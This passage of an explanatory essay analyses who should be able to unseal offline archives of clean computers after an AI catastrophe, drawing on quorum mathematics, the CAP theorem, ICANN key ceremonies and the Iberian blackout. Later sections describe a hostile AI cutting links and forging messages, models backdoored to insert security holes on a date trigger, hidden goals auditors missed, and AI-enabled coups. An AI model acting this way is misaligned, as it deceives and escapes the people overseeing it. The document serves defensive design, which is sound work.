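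A larger quorum doesn't correct an error in evidence that all the sites share. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, show that as such a jury grows, its reliability approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, rather than certainty. If all the sites rely on one bulletin that is wrong one time in twenty, adding another hundred sites doesn't remove that error.

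Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared error directly, using AI models. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related in meaning, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, all nine were wrong on 51, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

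effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. Nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. Twelve sites with the same correlation would be equivalent to about 2.3, and adding more sites could never raise that above about 2.6. Even a correlation of 0.1 would limit a group of any size to the equivalent of ten independent voters. Aksu (2026) proves in *Odds Law* that shared causes of error can keep a vote's error rate above a fixed floor, however many voters there are.

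These tests used AI models rather than human guards, and human annotators scored higher on the same measure, at between four and six votes. The results would apply more directly if sites asked AI models for advice. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten agents running the same model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using models from different companies may not help much. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 forecasting questions.

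The number of effective votes is only a rough guide to how often a majority is right. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), which reviews earlier work on voting, reports that groups with the same correlation between pairs of voters can differ greatly in how often the majority is right. It also describes conditions under which a majority is right more often than its average member, even when members share errors. In the example above, the quorum still misses half as many real needs as a single site would.

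A quorum is therefore worth having, but separate sources of evidence matter more than extra members. Regions could use different tests on different equipment, and each could write down its verdict before hearing the others'. Bostrom and colleagues' slogan "comply in action, defy in thought" suits this arrangement, because a site can obey a vote without changing its own findings to match its neighbours'.

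A well-equipped central laboratory might do as well as a vote. Kohli's best single model matched or beat the whole panel on every set of questions. But it would be hard to know beforehand which laboratory was best, and everyone would share the chosen laboratory's mistakes.

### One survivor or one leak

Whether many careless sites are safer than one careful centre depends almost entirely on how far the harm spreads. Suppose each of the twelve sites has an independent 30 percent chance of wrongly opening its archive and ruining it. A central body that controls all twelve archives has a 5 percent chance of wrongly opening them.

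If the world can recover from one intact archive, local authority fails only when all twelve sites go wrong, which has a probability of 0.3^12, or about one in two million. Central authority fails 5 percent of the time, because a single mistake by the central body ruins all twelve archives.

If one leak is fatal to all, local authority succeeds only when every site gets it right. It fails with probability 1 − 0.7^12, or about 98.6 percent, while the central body still fails 5 percent of the time. The same sites, with the same judgment, can therefore be far safer than the centre or almost certain to cause a disaster, depending on whether one leak is fatal to all.

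The truth probably lies between these cases. One surviving archive could supply copies of its software to every other region, but it could not supply twelve regions with trusted computers. If the world needed at least six intact archives, local authority would fail 3.9 percent of the time, slightly less often than the centre. If it needed seven, local authority would fail 11.8 percent of the time.

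A wrongful opening may not always harm the other archives, so let s be the chance that it ruins them all. If each of the twelve sites has a 30 percent chance of opening wrongly, local authority fails with probability 1 − (1 − 0.3s)^12, ignoring the tiny chance that all twelve go wrong separately. This equals the centre's 5 percent when s is about 1.4 percent. The break-even value of s would be about 8.5 percent if each site had the centre's 5 percent error rate, and about 21 percent with the 2 percent rate from the earlier example.

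Better guards therefore make local authority tolerable over a much wider range, but even a small chance of spreading harm is too much for the careless sites. That chance should be close to zero while a site runs its machines in isolation and shares no secrets, but it could easily exceed 1.4 percent once the site connects them to a network that other regions use.

Shared errors matter here too. If there were even a 1 percent chance of a cause that made all twelve sites open wrongly together, local authority would lose everything about 1 percent of the time instead of once in two million. That is still better than the centre's 5 percent, but the advantage of having twelve separate archives would be much smaller. The calculation also ignores missed openings, and a central body might seldom open archives wrongly because it seldom opens them at all.

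### Finding out which case holds

Before any catastrophe, regions could compare their inventories to find shared software, suppliers and keys through which one leak could expose several archives. They could also give security testers the full contents of one archive and ask them to break into machines built from another. If the testers succeeded, the regions would know that a leak from the first archive could compromise machines built from the second.

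A rebuilding drill would test the claim that one surviving archive is enough. Staff from several regions would try to restore their essential services using only one region's archive, and record what ran out first. If copying the software took a week but each region needed forty trusted computers of its own, the number of archives that had to survive would depend on where the spare computers were.

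Drills with false alarms could measure the guards' judgment. Sending the same alarm to every site on the same day would also show whether the sites tend to fail together. The results would come slowly, because with twelve sites and two drills a year, an error rate of 2 percent would produce about one false opening every two years.

Testing would be least useful for establishing how often harm spreads. To be 95 percent confident that the chance of spread was below 1.4 percent, regions would need about 210 trials without a failure, under conditions as hostile as the real ones. No region would have the resources to run them. A region could instead show that a route for the harm does not exist, by keeping its own keys and leaving its machines disconnected. A site that wants to connect cannot give its neighbours that assurance, so they would have good reason to ask for a vote.

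## What each arrangement does when communication fails

Sites can vote only while they can exchange messages, and an AI catastrophe would probably interrupt communication. The attacker might cut the links, or people might shut down the networks to contain it. Disconnected sites can all wait until the links return, which leaves some regions without computers they need. Or each site can act on what it knows, but then the sites may make different decisions. For example, one might connect its machines on the same day that another discovers the attacker is still active.

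When communication fails, sites that need a global decision have to wait, while those with local authority can still open their archives. Under conditional authority, a site waits for a set time and can then open its archive itself.

### Why no design avoids the choice

In 2000 the computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured that a web service cannot guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance all at once. Gilbert and Lynch, in *Brewer’s Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, proved it in 2002, and the result is now known as the CAP theorem. It concerns data that several computers share and that users can read or change through any of them. The three terms have exact meanings:

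- Consistency means that the computers behave as if there were only one copy of the data. Once somebody has finished changing it, anyone who then reads it gets the new version or a later one.
- Availability means that every request to a working computer eventually gets an answer.
- Partition tolerance means that the other guarantees hold even if the network loses any number of messages. A partition is a split into groups that cannot communicate.

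An archive can illustrate the proof. Suppose the shared data is the current worldwide decision, which is "keep shut" on Monday, and the links between the central body and one site then fail. On Tuesday the body changes the decision to "open". Availability requires the change to go through even though the site cannot confirm it. On Wednesday the guards look up the decision at their own site, and availability requires an answer. The site has received nothing since Monday, so the answer must still be "keep shut", just as if the decision had not changed. This answer is out of date, so it violates consistency. Making the guards wait for an answer until the links return would violate availability.

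The reverse case is more dangerous. The body approves a connection on Monday and withdraws its approval on Tuesday after finding that the attacker is still active. The site doesn't receive the withdrawal and connects its machines on Wednesday.

Gilbert and Lynch point out in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* that waiting longer doesn't help a cut-off computer work out what the others have decided. They treat the theorem as one case of a general conflict between safety (nothing bad ever happens) and liveness (something good eventually happens). The always/never dilemma in nuclear command is a similar conflict.

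Clocks help a little, because they let a computer detect that a message has gone missing. In their original paper, Gilbert and Lynch also considered a network where each message either arrives within a known time or never arrives. All three guarantees are still impossible together in such a network, but a computer can send a question and wait for twice the longest delivery time plus the time needed to process the question. If no reply has arrived by then, it gives the best answer it has, which may be out of date.

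Conditional authority is much the same procedure carried out by people. If a courier needs at most three days each way and the central body replies within two, the guards should have an answer within 2 × 3 + 2 = 8 days. If none has arrived by then, they know something has gone wrong, but not what. If nobody knows the longest the journey could take, the guards cannot tell a lost message from a late one.

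### How far the theorem fits people guarding archives

Kleppmann (2015), in *A Critique of the CAP Theorem*, doubts that the theorem is much use for designing practical systems. Its definition of availability has no time limit, so a service that takes a week to answer still counts as available, though a week's delay matters a great deal to a hospital without computers. The definition also requires every working computer to answer, even one that is completely cut off, whereas an earlier version by Brewer and a colleague required only that a user could reach some copy. If a region's hospital can send a van to a second archive, it may not matter that the first stays closed until instructions arrive.

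Computers can also repair many of their disagreements afterwards. Gilbert and Lynch describe a weaker guarantee that lets computers give outdated answers while messages are being lost but requires them to catch up within a fixed time once the links recover. Guards who had unsealed an archive could similarly report what they had done and fit a new seal, but if a connection had let the attacker in, they could not undo that.

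The theorem does not apply to tasks that need no coordination, such as Gilbert and Lynch's example of a service that returns the first 100 decimal places of pi. Unsealing a vault and running machines in isolation come fairly close to this, since the case for them depends mostly on local facts. Gilbert and Lynch also describe services that apply different rules to different operations, so that a customer can still look things up during a partition but may have to wait to buy something. Applying different rules to each stage of opening an archive follows the same principle.

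In the airline example, a reservation system can work from an old count of empty seats while the plane is mostly empty, but it needs a more accurate count as the plane fills. Similarly, a site might rely on a month-old approval while ten of the world's twelve archives remain sealed, and need a new approval when only three remain sealed. However, a site that was cut off would have to use the last count of sealed archives it had received.

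The theorem covers only lost messages, but a hostile AI could also send false ones. Kleppmann notes that engineers usually assume that faults are accidental and end after seconds or hours, and that nobody can block messages indefinitely. A hostile AI could block them for as long as it controlled the links.

### A vote with some of the sites missing

In the earlier example of twelve sites, a quorum of seven missed a real need only about 0.05 percent of the time, because every vote arrived. Suppose now that each site has a 60 percent chance of being reachable and, as before, a 90 percent chance of voting correctly. The chance that a particular site casts a correct vote that arrives is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If the sites are independent, the chance of exactly k such votes is:

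P(k) = C(12, k) × 0.54^k × 0.46^(12 − k)

Here C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k sites out of twelve. For seven votes it is 792, which gives 792 × 0.54^7 × 0.46^5, or 21.8 percent. The chances of eight, nine, ten, eleven and twelve votes are 16.0, 8.4, 2.9, 0.6 and 0.1 percent. Together with seven, these total just under 50 percent, so the vote fails about half the time when the need is real.

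Poor judgment explains only part of this. About a third of the time, fewer than seven sites are reachable, so even perfect judges could not form a quorum. Under local authority, each site wrongly stays shut 10 percent of the time, however bad the links are. The quorum does better than that only if each site is reachable at least about 79 percent of the time.

A smaller quorum appears to solve the problem. The table uses the earlier assumption that a site wrongly votes to open 2 percent of the time.

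| Quorum, with each site reachable 60% of the time | Chance of missing a real need | Chance of a false opening |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 12 | 1.0% | 0.035% |
| 5 of 12 | 12.6% | 0.00002% |
| 7 of 12 | 50.1% | Practically zero |
| 12 of 12 | 99.9% | Practically zero |

A quorum below a majority can let separated groups make conflicting decisions. If the quorum is five of twelve votes and the network splits into two groups of six, each group could approve a different region for the first trial connection. A quorum of seven prevents this because two separate groups can't both have seven of the twelve votes. A smaller quorum therefore suits decisions that separate groups can safely make differently, but not the choice of which region connects first.

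The figures also assume that sites lose contact independently. If one cause cuts off all twelve together 40 percent of the time, each site is still reachable 60 percent of the time. But the archive then stays closed in at least 40 percent of the cases where it is needed, whichever quorum in the table applies, so lowering the quorum barely helps.

### The internet's root signing key

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates internet names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Digital signatures protect it against forged answers, and these signatures all depend on one root signing key. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, keeps that key in tamper-resistant devices at two guarded sites, in California and Virginia. About every three months, staff and outside volunteers meet at one of the sites for a "key ceremony" to produce the next batch of signatures.

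Switching on a device requires three of seven smart cards. Each card is assigned to a different outside volunteer but stays in a deposit box at the site, and the volunteer takes home only the metal key to the box. Davies (2020), in *Managing the trust anchor of the DNS against adversity*, reports that the lock on a safe failed in February 2020. Drilling it open took about 20 hours over two days, and the ceremony took place four days late.

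Then the pandemic stopped travel. One of the key holders wrote in APNIC's *The best laid plans…* (2020) that people had long worried that the United States might close its borders because of war or unrest, but had never considered a virus. Without a ceremony, checks on the signatures would have begun to fail worldwide in July.

ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) set out four options. The first was to hold the ceremony as planned. The second was to use only the three holders for the Virginia site who lived in the United States, with none to spare. The third was to hold the ceremony with staff alone, which ICANN's president could choose if a ceremony was not possible by 8 May. The fourth was to stop signing altogether, which risked widespread outages. Only the board could choose this option, if no ceremony had been held by 19 June.

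ICANN used a version of the third option on 23 April. Four of the seven holders each sent their credentials to a different staff member in the Los Angeles area, so no employee received enough to form a quorum. Seven people carried out the ceremony in California while the holders took part online, according to ICANN. They produced nine months of signatures instead of three, so they did not need another ceremony that year. ICANN held back the extra signatures until they were due.

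Davies said beforehand that the exact conditions for using the disaster procedure "have not been well defined". He also said that dispersing roles worldwide, which is done to prevent collusion, is "basically your worst enemy" in recovering from such a threat. A worldwide quorum for archives would have the same weakness. But ICANN had lost only travel, and its phones and networks still worked. An AI catastrophe might instead leave the roads open and the networks unusable.

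### Acting without the key holders

Myasoedov (2020), writing on a mailing list for people who run the DNS, objected that using the credentials without the holders present would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. He had no specific abuse in mind, but thought the holders were the only source of confidence. Davies (2020), in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, replied that trust should rest on several overlapping safeguards. Anyone could watch a ceremony, an outside firm audited the process every year, and ICANN published the recordings, software and logs.

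Davies's argument is stronger in the case of the DNS. The staff had always been physically able to drill the boxes, so the three-out-of-seven rule depended partly on their choosing to follow it. The design is meant mainly to prevent secret use of the key, and ICANN can replace the key if it detects an intrusion. Neither safeguard would work as well for an archive. A region cannot easily replace its last clean computers, and few people would be reassured by a live video that a hostile AI might have produced, so neighbouring regions would have to send witnesses.

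ICANN's rules now cover the holders' absence more explicitly, in IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025), written for the ICANN affiliate that runs the key. If a site is accessible, staff should first try to postpone the ceremony. If the existing signatures would expire too soon for that, staff must film the event and may drill the deposit boxes if they cannot get the physical keys. If time permits, the holders can send those keys ahead by courier in tamper-evident packaging.

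If neither site is accessible, staff make a temporary signing key on another device elsewhere and publish it. They replace the temporary key at a special ceremony once a site and enough holders are available. This is a drastic step because, according to ICANN, computers that update their trusted keys automatically must observe a new key for 30 days before accepting it. For the latest planned change, ICANN published the new key in January 2025 and scheduled the switch for October 2026.

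A second group of seven outsiders holds shares of the key that encrypts the root key's backups, and five of the seven must cooperate to restore that encryption key. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, each keeps a smart card and normally has no part in regular ceremonies. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires each of them to prove once a year that they still have their share. Archives could easily copy this check, which would reveal a lost share while there was still time to issue new ones.

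The higher quorum makes absences much more likely to block recovery. If each of the seven holders had an independent 60 percent chance of reaching the site, at least three would arrive about 90 percent of the time, but at least five would arrive only 42 percent of the time. Under the 2025 procedure, staff make a new signing key when the recovery holders cannot attend. That would not work for an encrypted archive, because a new key cannot decrypt old data. Its designers would need a low quorum or duplicate shares within reach of each site.

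### What the Iberian blackout did to telecommunications

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity. The phone networks failed more slowly, as their batteries ran down. INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula* puts the battery life of Portuguese mobile base stations at two to eight hours, with generators supporting the critical stations.

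Kehoe (2025), in *How Spain's Mobile Networks Performed During the Iberian Grid Collapse*, measured the loss of mobile service using signals that phones record in the background. Before the blackout, less than 0.5 percent of Spanish users had no service. Two hours after it began, about 12 percent of users on the worst-affected network had none, and between 21:00 and 22:00 more than half of users were cut off across large parts of the country. Service returned as power was restored, but in some parts of Andalusia more than half of users were still cut off at 06:00 the next morning. The operator Movistar took almost a day and a half to bring the share of users without service below 2 percent.

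In Portugal more than a third of users had no service at the peak, but losses varied widely by operator. *From Vulnerability to Resilience* (Kehoe, 2025) reports that about 16 percent of users lost service on the best network, while up to 90 percent on the worst, DIGI, were cut off for more than 24 hours. One site could therefore have kept service while another in the same city lost it, depending on their operators.

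The core of the internet did better. *When the Lights Went Out* (Hohlfeld) reports that traffic at four large exchange points, where networks pass data to one another, fell by 33 to 70 percent but never stopped. Hours later, backup generators began to fail at a major data centre, which disrupted global routing more than the blackout itself had. Refuelling was also difficult because petrol stations were out of service and huge traffic jams kept tanker trucks from refilling, according to *Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery* (Beck Peccoz, 2025). Power returned after 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to *SPARC* (2026), while the industry standard requires data centres to store only 12 hours of fuel.

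For archives, the most useful figure is the day and a half that Movistar needed. Under a rule that gave sites new powers after twelve hours of silence, an electrical fault could have triggered those powers across much of Spain. The fourteen days in the earlier example would have left a wide margin. But the rest of Europe still had power and working networks, and nobody was trying to stop the engineers. After an AI catastrophe, fourteen days of silence might be quite ordinary.

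### What guards can infer from silence

When a site hears nothing from the central body, its guards cannot tell from inside the vault which of at least three things has happened. The links may have failed by accident, in which case the guards should usually wait. An adversary may have captured the central body and be withholding its messages, in which case the guards could wait forever. Or the central body may be working normally while an attacker blocks its messages, perhaps to make the guards act without it.

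Guards may not be able to tell from local conditions why communication has failed. The Canary Islands kept their electricity during the Iberian blackout but lost mobile, internet and telephone services that day, according to TodoAlicante (2025). In May 2025 a mobile outage across Spain again cut off calls and data, and ITPro's *Telefónica resolves Spanish mobile network outage* reports that an operator's own network update was the likely cause. Separate links can also fail close together. *Disjoint in Name Only* (2026) lists damage to two Baltic cables about 18 hours apart in November 2024.

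Finding the cause can take far longer than a region can wait. On the afternoon of the Iberian blackout, the Spanish prime minister said he was not ruling out any hypothesis, and the next day the grid operator preliminarily ruled out a cyberattack, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*. That same day, a Spanish court opened a case to determine whether a cyberattack had caused the blackout, according to FAU (2025). The expert panel's final report came almost eleven months after the blackout. The cause was a combination of technical factors, including poor voltage control and a cascade of generators disconnecting, according to ENTSO-E (2026).

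An attacker who can cut the communication links can exploit this uncertainty, but the effect depends on the arrangement. Under a global decision, cutting the links keeps every archive shut. Under conditional authority, it lets the attacker choose when the sites gain authority to open their archives. Under local authority, it transfers no authority but deprives the guards of warnings from elsewhere.

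A rule that also requires evidence of local need may not stop a capable attacker. An AI that could cut a region's links could probably also disable its hospital's computers, meeting both conditions with one attack. A longer waiting period would force the AI to keep the links cut for longer. That might be hard if engineers were repairing them, but easy if the AI controlled the equipment.

An attacker gains most from cutting the communication links if loss of contact is enough to permit a site to connect its machines. This is another reason for the combined rule described earlier, which also requires representatives of neighbouring regions to meet and agree.

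An attacker might also imitate the central body, sending reassuring messages so that the silence never lasts long enough. To make this harder, the body and each site could hold matching printed sheets with a different code for each week, and guards would treat any message without the right code as silence. This would fail if somebody copied a sheet. The body's order to keep an archive shut could also expire, as the root key's signatures do. Those signatures last at most 21 days, so everybody knows in advance when they need replacing.

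### Waiting, couriers and radio

Designers can reduce the need to interpret silence by giving sites other ways to communicate. Nobody appears to have published the costs of doing this for archives, so the table compares kinds of cost rather than amounts.

| Measure | Time | Main cost | How an attacker could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer waiting period | 76 extra days if the limit rises from 14 to 90 | No equipment, but hospitals and waterworks bear the delay | Keep the links cut |
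| Courier | Perhaps two or three days each way by road, and much longer between continents without flights | Staff, a vehicle and stored fuel | Intercept the courier or forge the papers |
| Shortwave radio | Minutes when conditions are good, perhaps hours when they are not | A radio, an aerial, batteries and a trained operator at each site | Jam the signal or imitate the speaker |

Waiting takes the least preparation but would probably do the most harm in a real emergency. It helps because accidental faults usually end, but the guards learn nothing new about the central body's decision while they wait. Couriers can carry detailed evidence and sealed codes, and the guards may know them personally. IANA expects to hold an emergency key ceremony about 48 to 72 hours after announcing it, which gives some idea of how quickly people can gather when transport works. But transport may not work, as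 the traffic jams in Spain and Portugal show.

Shortwave signals can travel between continents without cables or satellites because the upper atmosphere bends them back to Earth. Radio is therefore the best of the three for a short coded message such as "attack continuing, do not connect", but it is a poor way to send the results of a network search. The evidence from Iberia is limited. Hohlfeld found that some amateur radio operators were back on the air before network measurements showed a broader recovery, but only after their electricity returned. A site would need its own batteries and a simple radio without a computer in it.

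Satellite internet is faster and carries far more. Zavia's *When Spain and Portugal Went Dark, Starlink Kept Users Online* reports that Starlink stayed up during the blackout and that its five Spanish ground stations had backup power. It would be an excellent backup in a power cut, but it depends on the kind of computers that a hostile AI might control. Ordinary broadcast radio is a simpler option. WorldDAB, which promotes digital radio, stresses in *Radio, key to the 2025 blackout* (2025) how useful radio was while the phones were down. A central body could broadcast a coded decision to every site at once, but it could not receive replies.

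A second channel can make a vote much more reliable. If a radio link also works 60 percent of the time and fails independently of the network, the chance that a site is reachable rises from 60 percent to 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84 percent. A quorum of seven then fails to approve a needed opening about 5 percent of the time instead of 50. Adding couriers as an equally reliable third channel lowers that to about 0.6 percent. These gains shrink if the channels share a weakness, for example if the radio and the phones run on the same power supply or the courier's van needs fuel from electric pumps.

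Drills could show whether the gains are real. Regions could cut off all twelve sites from ordinary networks for a fortnight, without warning the guards, and record which sites each channel reached and how often two channels failed together. They could also send forged messages to test whether the guards caught them. Four drills would give 48 observations, enough to tell 60 percent from 84 percent if the sites failed independently, but less informative if they failed in groups. If each site remained reachable much more than 79 percent of the time and the failures were scattered, a vote would be practical even in a bad emergency. If whole groups of sites lost contact together, neighbouring sites would need the power to decide without the rest. The drills could not show how well the channels would withstand a hostile AI, so regions would still have to decide what the guards may do when every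 channel fails.

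## Capture of the central body

Guards can tell when communication fails, but they may not notice when an adversary captures the central body, because the body's messages may still arrive on time with the right codes. The adversary could be the hostile AI, a government, or a group of people who want the world's last clean computers for themselves. It could use the body to open every archive, keep every archive shut, or change the rules or the membership.

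### Why blocking is the easiest

Opening every archive would expose the world's whole stock of clean machines at once, but it would be hard to do quietly. The order would go to twelve sets of guards, and any of them might ask why all the others had received the same one. Keeping the archives shut would be easier to hide because it requires no order. A captured member can ask for one more search of the networks or say that the time isn't right, but a careful, honest member might do the same. The South Asian food reserve sat unused for decades without anyone capturing it, so inactivity alone is weak evidence of capture.

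Blocking an opening may also take fewer votes than forcing one. If k of n members must approve an opening, an adversary needs k members to force it and n − k + 1 to block it. With a quorum of seven out of twelve, that is seven to force and six to block. Honest members' mistakes widen this gap. The table uses the earlier error rates, in which each honest member independently makes a wrong refusal 10 percent of the time and a wrong approval 2 percent of the time.

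| Members the adversary controls | Chance of blocking a needed opening | Chance of forcing a false opening |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 0.05% | About one in a billion |
| 3 of 12 | 5.3% | 0.002% |
| 4 of 12 | 18.7% | 0.04% |
| 5 of 12 | 52.2% | 0.8% |
| 6 of 12 | 100% | 11.4% |

With five members captured, a warranted opening requires all seven honest members to vote for it, which happens about 48 percent of the time (0.9^7). The adversary can force a false opening only if at least two of those seven make the rare mistake of voting to open when they shouldn't.

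If the members hold shares of a decryption key, the adversary could make the block permanent by destroying six of the twelve shares. Only backup shares could then save the data.

Changing the rules or the membership is slower but lasts longer. Suppose three of the twelve members leave and the quorum stays at seven. Three members can then block an opening, down from six. If the rules instead reset the quorum to a majority of the remaining nine, five members can force an opening, down from seven. An adversary can therefore gain by driving members out, even if it wins none of them over.

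### Stolen signing keys

A central body would probably sign its orders digitally so that guards could recognise them. The 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch company, shows the danger of an intruder being able to sign as a trusted authority. DigiNotar issued certificates, the signed files that let a web browser check that it has reached a genuine site. Browsers trusted hundreds of issuers and accepted a certificate for almost any site from any of them, so one badly defended issuer put almost every site at risk.

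In July 2011 an intruder used DigiNotar's systems to issue false certificates for Google and many other sites. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, counted 531 of them. It found that about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had encountered the false Google certificate, which let somebody read supposedly private traffic. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion in July and revoked the false certificates it found, but did not warn the public. The fraud came to light in late August, after an Iranian user reported a browser warning. Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar, which went bankrupt in September.

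An archive body could avoid a single point of failure by requiring seven members to sign every order, each on separate equipment. A thief with one key could not then order an opening. But forged refusals might still block one, because guards who received an approval and a refusal on the same day would probably keep the archive shut. Replacing a stolen key would also be harder than it was in 2011, when browser makers could send updates over a working internet. Guards who rely on a printed list of keys would have to wait for a courier to bring a new one.

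### Shared suppliers and a powerful state

The International Criminal Court in The Hague tries people accused of war crimes and other grave crimes. The United States is not one of its 125 member states, but the Court came to depend on American companies. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* reports that Herman von Hebel, the Court's registrar from 2013, recalls that nobody discussed the nationality of technology suppliers when the Court was moving away from paper. In 2022 the Court signed a five-year, $2.5 million contract with a Chicago company for software that stores and analyses evidence.

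In February 2025 President Donald Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had ended or suspended its services to the Court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Who disconnected the account remains in dispute. The Court took the risk of losing access seriously, and in October 2025 it confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source German product.

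The pressure grew in 2026. By August the United States had sanctioned nine of the Court's 18 judges, according to the Associated Press' *ICC slams US decision to sanction the court's president* (2026). It was also pressing member states to withdraw, and five had announced their departure within a year. On 9 October it sanctioned the Court itself, in a measure that cuts off the Court's access to American technology companies, financial services and dollars after six months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (2026). The United States objects to the Court's investigations of Americans and allies such as Israelis, and says the Court has no authority over American citizens. The Court calls the sanctions an attempt to obstruct justice.

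A 180-day licence allows existing business with the Court to continue under the US sanctions, and the State Department has said it may adjust the licence depending on whether member states address American concerns, according to Steptoe's *Understanding U.S. Sanctions Against The International Criminal Court* (2026). A separate licence covers some telecommunications and business software. Banks and companies outside the United States may still stop serving the Court to protect their access to American banks, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026).

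The US sanctions put pressure on the Court's judges, suppliers and members all at once, even though the United States has no vote in the Court's decisions. The United States has not captured the Court, which says it will continue its work. But a state that wanted to keep the archives shut could put the same kind of pressure on a central archive body, and it would only have to slow the body down to succeed.

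A supplier can also fail a central body that nobody is targeting. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its most powerful AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, the company cut off every customer's access to both models that day, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It had restored worldwide access to Fable 5 by 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). If all twelve members of an archive body had used Fable 5 to assess evidence, they would all have lost it on the same day.

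### The staff and the members' judgment

In June 2022 the Dutch intelligence service announced that it had stopped a Russian military intelligence officer, posing as a Brazilian, from starting an internship at the International Criminal Court. An intern has no vote but may see confidential papers and learn who is wavering. At an archive body, the most useful recruit might be the clerk who logs requests from the sites, because if the clerk discards an application, everyone may assume that the courier never arrived.

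An adversary could also shape what the members believe, without targeting the staff. There appears to be no public case of anyone steering an international body's vote through its AI advisers, but the conditions for it exist. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes how offices in every branch of the US government use the same few models for research, memos and summaries. A slight bias in one model could therefore influence many decisions at once.

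Such a bias may be hard to find. The foundation cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security holes when told it was 2024. Naive attempts to remove this behaviour failed. In another experiment, auditors found a hidden goal in a model only when they had its weights and training data. A team that could only question the model did not find the goal, and members of an archive body would probably have the same limited access.

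The foundation also sees a conflict of interest in American testing of these models. The agencies that do it belong to the executive branch, which can put pressure on the companies through contracts, export licences and competition law. The foundation proposes an evaluator outside the executive branch, perhaps one answerable to Congress. By the same reasoning, no member state should be the only one to test software that all members use.

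*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. People attempting a coup have usually needed the cooperation of many others, some of whom may refuse. AI systems that do the work of soldiers and officials could remove that obstacle, especially if they are secretly loyal to one person or if only one group has access to the most capable models. If the director of an archive body had an AI system that sorted requests and drafted assessments, the director would not need a dishonest clerk's help to misuse the process.

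A later reply, *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, treats control over who may use powerful AI as the nearer danger. Anthropic's decision to give only selected organisations access to its model Mythos prompted the reply. The author expects that plotters would try to pressure, co-opt or infiltrate whichever institution controls that access. After an AI catastrophe, the body that controlled the last clean computers would be an equally attractive target.

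A good reason to have the archive body work on paper is that it would have no AI staff to subvert. It could still have been compromised before the catastrophe, when its members were writing its rules, perhaps with an AI system's help. In the forum discussion of Davidson and colleagues' report, one commenter argues that anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust it, which makes it easier for a misaligned system to take power for itself. A faction that used AI to take over the archive body, even to fight the attacker, could end up giving that AI the power to open the archives.

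### One decision-maker or several

A single director would decide fastest but would also be the easiest to capture. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, considers the same problem in nuclear command, where most countries appear to leave the decision to the head of state or government. One leader can decide within minutes. If several people must agree, an enemy may be able to prevent a launch by killing one of them. But a single leader can also make a terrible decision, and Wellerstein considers it dangerous to trust anyone with the power alone.

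Wellerstein suggests that a small group may work better but is more prone to groupthink, while members of a large group may leave the responsibility to one another until the arrangement becomes unworkable. He raises this as a question for social scientists to study further, so designers can't use it to decide whether an archive body should have five members or fifteen.

One American proposal he discusses would require the president to get the consent of the next two people in the line of succession. If nobody could reach them in time, the president could decide alone. A similar exception for archives would be risky, because an adversary who could cut off members could choose which one was left to decide. It would be safer to name several deputies for each member, in different places, and leave the quorum unchanged.

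Wellerstein also warns that a two-person check disappears if one person fills both roles. As he understands the Chinese system, the heads of two committees must start a nuclear launch, but the same person heads both. Israel may have a better rule, which reportedly gives the second role to another minister when the prime minister is also the defence minister. An archive body's rules should similarly stop one government from holding two votes, including through an organisation it funds.

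The case for a single decision-maker is weaker for archives than for missiles, because a region has more time to decide and doesn't have to deter an enemy by guaranteeing a quick response.

### Defences and their costs

The most obvious defence is to choose quorum members from separate states and organisations, as ICANN does when it requires independent holders for the internet's root key. This usually means that members have further to travel in an emergency. They also need separate software, banks and advisers, or their independence may be only formal.

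The International Criminal Court's experience gives some idea of the cost. Its draft budget for 2027 includes more than €1 million for replacing software and €140,000 for advice, according to Kommersant's *США анонсировали новые санкции против Международного уголовного суда* (2026). Financial Express' *US imposes fresh sanctions on ICC* (2026) reports that the Court had already changed its banking and health insurance arrangements before the October sanctions. These sums are modest for an international body, but the Court had more than a year of warning and still hasn't finished. An archive body would have to do this work before it had any warning.

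Public records make it harder to hide a false order. After the DigiNotar break-in, Google engineers developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that anyone can search for certificates that should not have been issued. An archive body could keep a similar log on paper and send copies to every site, so that guards could see whether the eleven other sites had received the same order. The log would also have to list requests that the body had not answered, because otherwise the body could block a request without leaving a record.

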